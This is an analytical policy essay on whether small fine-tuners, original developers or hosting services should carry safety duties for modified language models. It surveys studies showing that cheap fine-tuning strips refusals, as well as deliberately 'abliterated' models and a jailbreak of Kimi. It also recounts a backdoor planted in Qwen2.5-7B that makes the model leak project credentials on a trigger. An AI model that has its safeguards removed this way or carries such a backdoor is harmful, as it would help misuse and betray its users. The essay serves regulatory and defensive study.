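# Can Small Fine-Tuners Bear Safety Duties for the AI Models They Modify?

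## How fine-tuning weakens safety training, and who does it

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to make it better at a particular task. A clinic's software supplier might fine-tune a general chat model on medical questions, and a hobbyist might fine-tune one to write stories in a certain style. The existing model is called the base model, and the organisation that trained it is the original developer. Anyone else who trains it further is a fine-tuner, and the result is a derivative model. Original developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training, and a fine-tuner who never tests for this may not find out.

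Regulators have mostly begun with original developers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call this a sensible starting point because those companies generally have the resources to act, but they add that fine-tuners can undermine the original developers' safety measures. Many fine-tuners are individuals or small firms with little money for testing, so it is unclear how much of the duty they could bear and how much should fall on original developers, model-hosting websites or publicly funded services.

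### How a model gets its refusals, and how others retrain it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The developer first sets these numbers by training the model on an enormous body of text. At that stage, the model will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one.

Safety training comes after a model's original training. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, describe the usual procedure in four steps. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model on them. Second, people rank alternative answers to each prompt, and the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people prefer. Third, the reward model scores the main model's answers to new prompts, and the developer trains the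 main model to give answers that score well. Fourth, developers red-team the model, meaning that they deliberately try to make it misbehave, and repeat the training on any faults they find. Spelda and Stritecky argue that this procedure adapts a model to a role but cannot guarantee its safety, because no set of human preferences will cover every harmful thing the model picked up from its original training data.

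A fine-tuner starts from the weights that come out of this process, written θ, and looks for a change Δθ that makes the desired answers more probable. With prompts $u_i$ and answers $a_i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

No term in that sum rewards the model for refusing a harmful request. Unless the fine-tuner includes refusals in the data, the model keeps refusing only to the extent that the new training happens not to change that behavior.

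Full fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, in which the change to each chosen weight matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices. It costs far less than full fine-tuning. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted models of one to 2.6 billion parameters by training between 0.24% and 0.41% of their weights on a gaming graphics card. The author is an independent researcher, and a great deal of fine-tuning happens at roughly this scale.

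Fine-tuners can work with open-weight models or use a hosted service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anybody can download, run and alter without continuing to depend on the provider. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads a dataset, the original developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the finished model but never sees the weights. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering such a service or planning one, and warned that it brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. A hosting company can still inspect the data and mix in its own safety examples, which the original developer cannot do once someone has downloaded the weights.

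### What ordinary training data does to refusals

The founding result comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they studied an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and one they could reach only through a hosted service, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had a stronger model, GPT-4, grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

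They first tested what attackers could do by fine-tuning models on deliberately harmful data. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8% and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 50.0%, and the GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20. Another set of ten examples did comparable damage, even though it contained no toxic text and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged it.

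The researchers then trained the models as an ordinary customer would, with a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. On Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. On Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. The Llama-2 runs used the official settings, and harsher settings weakened safety further. Safety weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a fine-tuner who spot-checks a couple of topics could easily miss the damage.

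Both models are now old. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which date from 2024 and are still small by current standards. They used the same set of harmful instructions but a different model as judge, so their rates are not exactly comparable with the 2023 ones. They also tracked MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives their results for training on Alpaca.

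| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Low-rank, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Low-rank, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
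| Low-rank, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Low-rank, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The low-rank Llama model trained on 5,000 examples should probably worry a regulator more than the headline jump to 75.4% after 100 harmless examples. It answered 44.8% of harmful requests but lost about three points on MMLU, so it would look like a success to its maker. The model that reached 75.4% also lost nearly 14 points of general knowledge, and the version of it trained on 5,000 examples scored not far above the 25% that guessing would give, so a competent developer would discard both. Qwen, trained the same way as the low-rank Llama model on the same data, barely changed, so no one could have predicted either outcome from the training data.

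Guo and colleagues argue that harmless data can weaken safety training because that training leaves a model's knowledge of harmful things in place and teaches it a narrow route, concentrated in the last layers, from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers disturbs those layers enough that the model complies, although it still recognises the request as harmful. When they copied the final layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys other explanations, which put more weight on refusals being confined to the first few words of an answer, or on the similarity between the new data and the original safety data. These explanations are mostly compatible. Screening the dataset is not enough to keep a fine-tuned model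 safe. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, Llama-3.1-8B still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

### How large the loss is in practice

Laboratory runs on Alpaca may exaggerate how much fine-tuning weakens safety training in real products. Paramkusham's models are closer to what a small firm would build, with low-rank training on roughly 9,500 to 15,000 examples from medicine, law or finance. Across 216 runs, the share of harmful requests that the safety-trained models answered rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest average increase for any one model and field was about ten points, for Google's Gemma-2 2B on medical data. The larger loss in the study was in truthfulness. One plausible reason for the gap with Guo's results is that Alpaca teaches a model to do whatever it is asked, while exam questions and contract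 clauses do not, but the two studies also differ in model size and in how they score refusals.

There is some reason to doubt the scoring. Paramkusham counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", but the search missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. This error inflated one model's failure rate several-fold and falsely suggested that its safety had collapsed.

Audits of published models give a mixed picture too. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of two small base models from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site for sharing models). Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the official chat version. One of the eight is Meta's own raw model from before safety training, which is hardly a fine-tune. Without it the average drop is about 3.1 points, most of which comes from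 one other model. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety, and got worse mainly by refusing harmless requests. The sample favours well-documented models and includes some that their makers made unsafe on purpose. One model whose refusals had been deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points, which suggests either that the base model refused little to begin with or that the score is a crude measure.

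Medical models show larger effects. *JMedEthicBench*, a 2026 test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical fine-tunes with the Qwen3 models they came from. Scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its original models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. So serious teams working in a sensitive field can make a model less safe, though at least one has made its models safer.

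A fine-tuner therefore cannot tell in advance how much harm, if any, a given run will do. The usual signs of quality do not help either. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that scores both safety and output quality, reports that quality often held steady or improved while harmful behaviour returned.

### Who fine-tunes

Williams and colleagues count individuals, academic researchers, startups, small and medium-sized firms and multinationals among those who modify models, plus a few who want to cause harm. Their category is somewhat wider than fine-tuning because it includes people who build tools around a model without retraining it. They put the number of such developers in the thousands. As a sign of growth, they cite Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows such modifications and grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. They also point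 out that original developers have neither the capacity nor the sector knowledge to make a legal or clinical version of their model for everyone who needs one.

Counting the models is harder. In early 2025 Williams and colleagues cited more than 900,000 on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million that August, and Gomes puts the total at over two million by 2025. These figures include original models as well as derivatives, and image and speech models as well as chatbots, so they give only an upper limit on the number of derivatives there. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning, and 7% to models that had been modified two or more times. In the second group, a fine-tuner may have started from a model whose refusals someone else had already weakened.

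Fine-tuners mostly start from a few developers' base models, and the leading developer has changed. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and has since dropped to 11%. A rule that puts the duty on original developers would therefore depend heavily on Alibaba. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that later generations of derivatives have shorter descriptions that rely more on templates and automatically generated text, which may make it harder for a hub or regulator to trace a derivative back to its maker's choices.

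### Accident, intent and new capability

Fine-tuning can raise risk in three ways, and the arguments over who should be responsible go wrong when they run them together.

The most common worry is that fine-tuners weaken a model's safety training by accident, which is what the experiments with Alpaca and medical data measure. They want a better product and do not know that the model's refusals have weakened. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutoring chatbot for high-school students whose maker trusted the base model's safety training and took no further precautions. Fine-tuners like this have good reason to fix the problem once a test reveals it.

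Some people remove a model's refusals deliberately. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means altered to stop refusing, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is under half of one percent of the site's two million models, though the search is a crude measure because people can remove refusals without using the word. Requiring these uploaders to test their models would accomplish little, because they already know the refusals have been removed and often advertise it. Not everyone who wants fewer refusals means harm. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its servers in 2026, the guardrails on leading closed models blocked the work as a suspected attack, so the company turned to open-weight models.

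Fine-tuning can give a model new capabilities without changing what it refuses to do. A security firm might train a model to find weaknesses in its clients' software and end up with one that is also better at attacking other people's. Williams and colleagues draw on a 2023 study of techniques for improving models that have already been trained. Most of the techniques raised test performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Checking for such a capability takes expertise in the relevant field, and a standard set of harmful questions would not reveal it. The original developer would also have difficulty finding it, since it cannot foresee every way others will use the model.

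### The record of real-world harm

In March 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable examples of fine-tuners causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". They suggested that this was because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused an injury, and because journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI system without asking which model it was built on or whether anyone had altered it. The closest examples they found were deepfakes. People had modified image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make fakes more realistic, and fake pornography and disinformation were circulating, but the researchers could not show that a modified model had made any particular image. The British government was concerned enough to propose a criminal offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, which would be a case of deliberate modification.

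Later reporting shows how easily fine-tuning can be confused with other ways of getting around safeguards. The main example in the CBS News article is Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The security firm Mindgard got it to explain how to make a bomb by manipulating its instructions, without retraining it, and nobody was hurt. The case is evidence that safeguards are weak in general, but it provides very little evidence about fine-tuners.

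The case for placing safety duties on small fine-tuners therefore rests more on test scores than on documented injuries, at least where safety training is lost by accident. The scores measure how often a model agrees to answer, but a one-billion-parameter model that agrees to explain a weapon may well explain it wrongly. Still, the scarcity of documented harm is weak reassurance, because a person defrauded by a chatbot's output cannot know whether the model was fine-tuned.

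## The case for holding fine-tuners responsible

The case for giving fine-tuners safety duties rests on control. A fine-tuner chooses the training data and settings, usually knows what the product is for, and is often the last to handle the weights before the public uses the model. A software supplier that trains a chat model on medical questions knows that nurses or patients will use it, and can test it with a few hundred questions before release. The company that made the base model may not know the supplier exists.

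Williams and colleagues point out that original developers are unlikely to foresee every modification, whereas the risks of adapting a model to one field may be fairly easy to foresee for whoever adapts it. They make the second point about tort law, which in principle already obliges everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. EU data-protection law also covers any personal data in a fine-tuning set. A small firm therefore already has legal duties, and a rule specifying which checks to run would help an honest firm as well as bind it.

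The control argument is stronger for open-weight models. By early August 2026 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting such models. Even these signatories concede that the weights, once released, "are beyond the original developer's control". A downloaded model keeps its refusals until somebody changes it, so Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, overstated the problem when he told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". But the original developer cannot prevent the change.

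The argument is stronger for some small fine-tuners than for others. A start-up that runs a model inside its own product made the change, knows how the model is used and still holds the weights. A hobbyist who uploads a model to Hugging Face also made the change, but doesn't know who will download it or why, and loses control of it on uploading it, just as the original developer did by releasing the weights.

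### How a cheap modification defeats duties on original developers

Under a law that binds only original developers, a company could train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, test it and meet every requirement. Someone else could then fine-tune the refusals away. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people can do this to open-weight models quickly and cheaply, and Qi and colleagues did it to a hosted model for less than $0.20. The regulator could not order anyone to stop, because the developer complied and the law places no duties on the fine-tuner.

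A company could also exploit the gap on purpose. Williams and colleagues describe an original developer that is barred from training on certain data and sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on them instead. As a partial fix, they suggest holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the work, whichever legal entity carries it out. That would cover the subsidiary but not an independent firm that buys access to the model and does the same training on its own behalf. To cover that firm, the law has to place some duty on fine-tuners.

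This gap matters only if the base model was worth regulating. Williams and colleagues would therefore apply duties only to people who modify a model the law already covers, which would probably leave out many hobby projects.

### Six kinds of duty

Williams and colleagues sort the possible duties into six kinds. The examples in the table are theirs, reworded.

| Kind of duty | Example |
|---|---|
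| Registration | Register with the authority before modifying any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power |
| Documentation | Update the original developer's model card (a short description published with the model) to record the changes |
| Testing | Produce a safety case for the modified model |
| Safeguards | Add protections, such as further safety training, if the modification altered the original ones |
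| Reporting | Monitor for safety incidents, record them and report them to the original developer |
| Internal policies | Keep a written policy on how the fine-tuner will comply with copyright law |

The duties vary widely in how much they demand and what they achieve. A hobbyist could update a model card in an afternoon. Registration and documentation would tell regulators who is fine-tuning and what they are changing, though they would not make any model safer by themselves. Incident reports would help fill the gap in evidence about real-world harm. Testing and safeguards cost more, but they address the loss of refusals directly.

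EU food law shows what a modest documentation duty could look like. Every food business must be able to identify who supplied a product and whom it sold the product to, so that inspectors can trace contamination in both directions. Williams and colleagues suggest that fine-tuners might similarly record which model they started with and how they modified it. A hobbyist could keep that record, but couldn't list everyone who downloaded the modified model.

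### Relying on the original developer's safety case

The testing duty in the table would be heavy if fine-tuners had to start from nothing. Few small teams could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Williams and colleagues also worry that there may be too few experts to write safety cases for everyone, and that regulators would examine each one less thoroughly if they had more to read.

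They propose a lighter alternative, in which the fine-tuner could show that the modified model stays within the bounds of the original developer's safety case. If the original developer argues that its model is safe because it knows too little to help with a serious cyberattack, someone who trains it on contract law would need to show only that its hacking ability has not improved. It would matter much less if the model refused fewer harmful requests. If the developer instead argues that the model knows how to help but refuses, the fine-tuner would have to show that it still refuses. Original developers could help by building in margins for likely modifications, which Williams and colleagues call buffers, and by specifying when a fine-tuner has exceeded them.

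This makes the fine-tuner's duty depend on the original developer having written a safety case and shared enough of it. Williams and colleagues accept that the law may need to compel that sharing. It would also be hard to define the limit by the training itself, such as by capping the number of examples, because Guo and colleagues found that the same low-rank training on the same data can badly weaken one model's refusals and barely change another's. A usable limit would have to refer to test results, so the fine-tuner would still have to run the tests.

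Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers, and add duties for some fine-tuners only if modified models kept causing harm. The duties would apply to anyone who knowingly made a regulated model's safeguards significantly weaker, or had other reason to believe that their changes created unacceptable risk. These fine-tuners would have to register, then show either that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with it, for example by confining the model to a restricted environment.

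Under that trigger, a fine-tuner who never tests the model may never learn enough for the duty to apply. An explicit warning from the original developer would narrow this problem, because it would count as a reason to believe. A simpler solution would be to require everyone the law covers to run a basic test, whatever they know.

### Modified aircraft and generic drugs

Other industries already put duties on people who change someone else's product. In the United States and the EU, nobody may use an aircraft commercially without a type certificate, which shows that the design meets safety regulations. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wing tips to save fuel, must get a supplemental type certificate. It must test and document how the change affects the aircraft's performance and safety, and the regulator judges the whole aircraft with the new part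 fitted. Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on things like weight, balance and structural strength, get lighter treatment. A very extensive redesign may need a new type certificate.

Williams and colleagues conclude from this that regulators should judge a modification by its effect on the whole system and give small changes less scrutiny than large ones. The first principle applies well to fine-tuning, since training on harmless data can change how a model responds to harmful requests. The second is harder to apply because the size of a fine-tuning run is a poor guide to its effect, whereas an engineer can weigh a wing tip before fitting it. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most of Llama's refusals under full fine-tuning but did no damage under low-rank training. A fine-tuner therefore cannot know whether a change is minor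 before testing it.

The aviation comparison barely applies to hobbyists. The aviation rule applies at the point of commercial use, but a hobbyist who uploads a storytelling model for free has no product, no operator and no defined use to judge the model against. The supplemental certificate also depends on a certified original. Base models have no type certificate, and hobbyists usually cannot see the original developer's internal test data, so they have no full baseline for measuring their changes.

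Generic drugs are a closer analogy. A company that copies a brand-name medicine must show regulators that the copy is equivalent before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, requires the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. A similar rule for AI would require fine-tuners to show that the modified model does as well as the original on safety benchmarks, or that it meets an agreed standard.

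A hobbyist with an open-weight model could do part of this without the original developer's help, by downloading the original, giving both versions the same public set of harmful questions, and comparing the answers. Paramkusham made this kind of comparison on a gaming graphics card. The missing test data matters more for dangerous capabilities. A derivative could refuse as often as its original but be much better at finding software flaws, and a hobbyist who has never seen the original developer's tests for that skill couldn't repeat them.

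The drug comparison has other weak points. A generic manufacturer is trying to make the same drug, while a fine-tuner wants the model to behave differently, so a regulator would have to specify which behaviours must stay the same. It would also have to specify the reference model. This should be the original developer's release, because a derivative of a model whose refusals someone had already removed could match its parent and still be unsafe. The drug rule, like the aviation one, is enforced by blocking sales, so it would have little effect on someone who isn't selling anything.

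### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA published joint guidance for businesses that run open-weight models, which Microsoft announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies warn that these businesses may have to supply safety and security controls that a closed model's provider would otherwise handle. Their reason is again the control argument that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, so the provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. They add that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

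Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to first check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file they received is the one its publisher released. If there is no signature, they should record the model's integrity as an open risk. They should also filter the model's inputs, moderate its outputs, restrict access and have people oversee it, partly because they can update these controls faster than anyone can retrain a model. A start-up running its own service could do most of this, but a hobbyist who publishes weights cannot make the next user keep any of these controls in place.

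The guidance is voluntary and covers businesses whether or not they have fine-tuned a model. It supports the idea that responsibility should follow the weights. So does Mazin Gilbert, head of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, who says in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that businesses must secure the systems they deploy. Neither source argues for a legal duty on small fine-tuners.

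Both companies also have a commercial interest in open weights. They signed the July letter, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA then launched an alliance calling for regulatory support for open models. Microsoft has announced plans to sell access to NVIDIA's open-weight models through its cloud service and to host models that customers have fine-tuned elsewhere. NVIDIA also expects to acquire Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Companies that earn more when more people run open weights benefit when responsibility passes to the users who download them.

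Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells closed models. It did not sign the letter, and Cybernews reports that its head of international described open-weight models as carrying "more risk by definition". Independent experiments also found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals without much loss of performance, so the technical claim in the guidance holds regardless of either side's interests. But that does not mean users should carry the whole burden, and Microsoft and NVIDIA have since taken on some of it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools built with Microsoft and others for testing models and training them further to correct weaknesses.

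### What fine-tuners cannot see, and those who mean harm

Many fine-tuners lack the information to see the risk they are supposed to manage. Researchers at the security firm F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, say that most developers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data and that nobody can guarantee the integrity of the training process. Help Net Security also describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model encountered the trigger while running through a coding tool, it handed over the project's credentials. A small firm could fine-tune such a model, see it pass every refusal test, and still ship the backdoor.

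This is a good argument against making fine-tuners guarantee that their models are safe. It is a much weaker argument against requiring them to check what they can see, including where the file came from and whether the new model refuses less often than the original. A customer using hosted fine-tuning can also compare refusals by putting the same questions to both versions, although it cannot repair the weights and may have to ask the original developer to act. It would be unfair, though, to hold a two-person company responsible for failing to find faults that were already in the base model.

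The other half of the objection, that people who mean harm will ignore the duty, is correct. Williams and colleagues expect some honest fine-tuners to ignore it too, because they lack the money to comply or think they won't be caught. Still, a legal duty would let a regulator act directly against someone who strips a model's safeguards. At present, the original developer's terms of use typically forbid this, and enforcement is up to the developer. The regulator's power would be most useful against a company with an address and customers to lose, including one that moved its riskier training to a subsidiary. It would do very little against an anonymous uploader in another country unless the site hosting the model also took it down.

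## The case for placing the duty on the original developer

A regulator that relies on fine-tuners has to deal with thousands of them, some of whom upload their models anonymously. Original developers are far fewer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of significant AI models in 2025 that includes 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and Britain. The companies behind these models know what went into the training, hold the results of their own safety tests, and can hire specialists to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A start-up that fine-tunes one of these models for legal work usually has none of these advantages.

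Precautions in the base model also reach everyone who builds on it. Most new derivatives now start from Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba made Qwen's refusals harder to remove, those derivatives would start out safer without any effort from their makers, provided the improvement survived fine-tuning, which is far from certain. Derivatives inherit flaws in the same way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company hosting a model can fix a fault for everybody at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model helps only the fine-tuners who adopt it.

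Developers of open-weight models cannot control a model after releasing it, but they chose to release it knowing that nobody could take it back. This weakens the argument that responsibility should follow the weights. After release, nobody controls every copy, so any precaution that has to cover all of them must be taken while the developer still does.

The claim that original developers are rich is weaker. Hedlin reports that some companies making open-weight models struggle to raise money, because investors see less profit in a product that anyone can download for free. A duty that OpenAI could easily afford might be a serious expense for these companies.

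Williams and colleagues expect that rules on original developers will have to cover modification by others. They suggest that these developers have a duty to identify which modifications are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and to put safeguards in place where feasible.

### Seven duties and where they work

Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty that a law could place on original developers. They accept that many would be impractical for open models, but they think that testing before release, combined with clear limits on safe use, would still help. The table separates the duties that seem impractical for open models from those that could still help.

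| Duty | Example | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check whether modification by others could increase risk | Works before release and on each customer's model | Works only before release |
| Safety margins | Take stricter precautions to allow for likely modifications | Works | Works, but the margin must be wider |
| Monitoring | Watch for fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and cut off access | Works | Fails |
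| Vetting | Refuse customers who have broken the rules before | Works | Works only while the developer restricts downloads |
| Limits on modification | Block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, or check it further | Works | Fails |
| Licence terms | Prohibit fine-tuning that would weaken safeguards | Works, because the developer can close the account | Hard to enforce |
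| Sharing information | Tell fine-tuners what the model can and cannot do, and supply tests for modified versions | Works | Works |

Testing by the original developer looks like good value because fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training. A developer could fine-tune its own model many times before release and publish the results. If Meta had published results like those Guo and colleagues later found for Llama-3.1-8B, every small fine-tuner would have been warned of something none of them could have worked out in advance.

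Safety margins and limits on modification mainly address new capabilities. A developer that applies a margin judges the model as if others had already improved it. The margin would have to be large, since cheap changes after training can add a great deal of capability. A cap on compute would stop an ambitious attempt to make a model better at hacking, but it would miss most accidental damage, which even a very small training run can cause.

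A service that vets customers can recognise people it has served before, but it would need a central register to spot someone who misused another company's model, as Williams and colleagues note.

Licence terms are easy to write but do little once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited military use. Williams and colleagues mention that a contract could give licences more force by making the fine-tuner liable for fines imposed on the original developer. That would put the burden back on the small firms that this approach is supposed to relieve.

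### What hosted services already check

Hosted services already do some of this. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the procedure for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 as it stood in late 2025. When a customer uploads training data, Microsoft scans it for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds too much in any category, the job fails and the customer is told which category caused the failure. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and Microsoft does not charge for a training run that fails either check.

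The second check matters more for accidental damage, because a scan of the data will not catch harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. However, the four categories are narrow and exclude the areas, such as malware and fraud, where Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage. The test also applies a fixed threshold, so a model could refuse noticeably less often than the original model and still pass.

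OpenAI checks more widely. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, it tests each finished model in 13 categories, including advice on committing illegal acts, and blocks any model that fails too often in any of them. It also tells customers to run their own tests for their particular use. This is close to ideal for a two-person company, because the developer runs the general safety test automatically and the company has to check only what is specific to its product.

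But OpenAI is closing the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that organisations that had never fine-tuned a model were barred from starting on 7 May 2026, and that existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. The notice gives no reason. Tessl, a software vendor, connects the decision with newer models needing less fine-tuning, and nothing suggests that OpenAI made it for safety. Microsoft still documented its own fine-tuning service in May 2026, but some small firms that leave OpenAI will probably move to open-weight models, and no one will test the modified models unless the firms do it themselves.

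### A framework for open weights

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for open-weight models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, published it in 2026. It has no legal force. Under general safety frameworks, developers are expected to vet customers, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model, so Tse and colleagues move most of the work to before release.

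Tse and colleagues want developers to first filter hazardous material out of the training data, reasoning that nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never acquired. They admit that a user could still supply the missing knowledge later, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. After training, they want the developer to attack the model as a well-funded opponent would, by fine-tuning it on harmful data, editing its weights and giving outside auditors full access. The developer should then judge the model by the worst version it produces. They also want the threshold for dangerous capability set lower than for a closed model, because the developer cannot intervene later.

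The result places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and watch for reports of problems. In the yellow zone, the developer should stage or restrict the release, such as by giving access to vetted researchers or offering a hosted service, while it decides whether to publish. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. Z.AI followed something like the yellow route with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

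Much of this does little for the ordinary small fine-tuner. The framework covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, and many hobbyists start from much smaller models. Its hardest tests measure what a determined attacker could extract, whereas a tutoring company needs to know whether fine-tuning on harmless homework data will weaken the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues do list accidental loss of safety training as a risk, but the measures that would help with it are more modest: detailed documentation released with the weights, and a guard model, which is a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. Although a malicious user can switch off the guard model, a start-up has every reason to leave it on.

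The framework also does not specify who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model and causes harm. Tse and colleagues call that an open question.

### What EU law makes developers disclose

EU law already imposes part of the information duty. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to make information and documentation available to certain users. According to Williams and colleagues, the Act also expects providers to cooperate with developers who build on their models, so that those developers can meet their own obligations. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties that include evaluating the model and protecting it against cyberattack.

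A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, so the code steers them towards safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the model's future users.

This is useful to a small fine-tuner but incomplete, because a developer could presumably describe a model's abilities and limits accurately without ever having tested what fine-tuning does to its refusals. Williams and colleagues propose voluntary guidance that comes closer to what a small team needs. Developers would recommend tests for modified models, number their versions clearly, and tell fine-tuners whenever possible if a change seems to have increased risk. A law could require developers to recommend tests without adding much work, since they already have their own, although they might want to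 keep tests for the most dangerous capabilities private.

### The comparison with bomb-making ingredients

Some fertilisers and other common chemicals can be used to make explosives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) aims to limit the general public's access to these substances and ensure that sellers report suspicious transactions. Williams and colleagues use it as a model for duties on AI developers. A company selling ammonium nitrate, for example, must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and obtain documents such as a licence. According to a European Parliament summary, sellers may refuse a suspicious transaction and must report it within 24 hours of judging it suspicious.

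Hosted fine-tuning is a good fit for the comparison with selling a restricted substance. The developer deals with each customer separately, can ask what the model is for, and can report someone who uploads a file of nerve-agent recipes. The comparison fails for downloadable weights, because there is no sale at which to check anyone, and anyone who downloads the weights can make unlimited copies. A rule meant to keep a substance away from the public would, if applied literally, end open-weight release.

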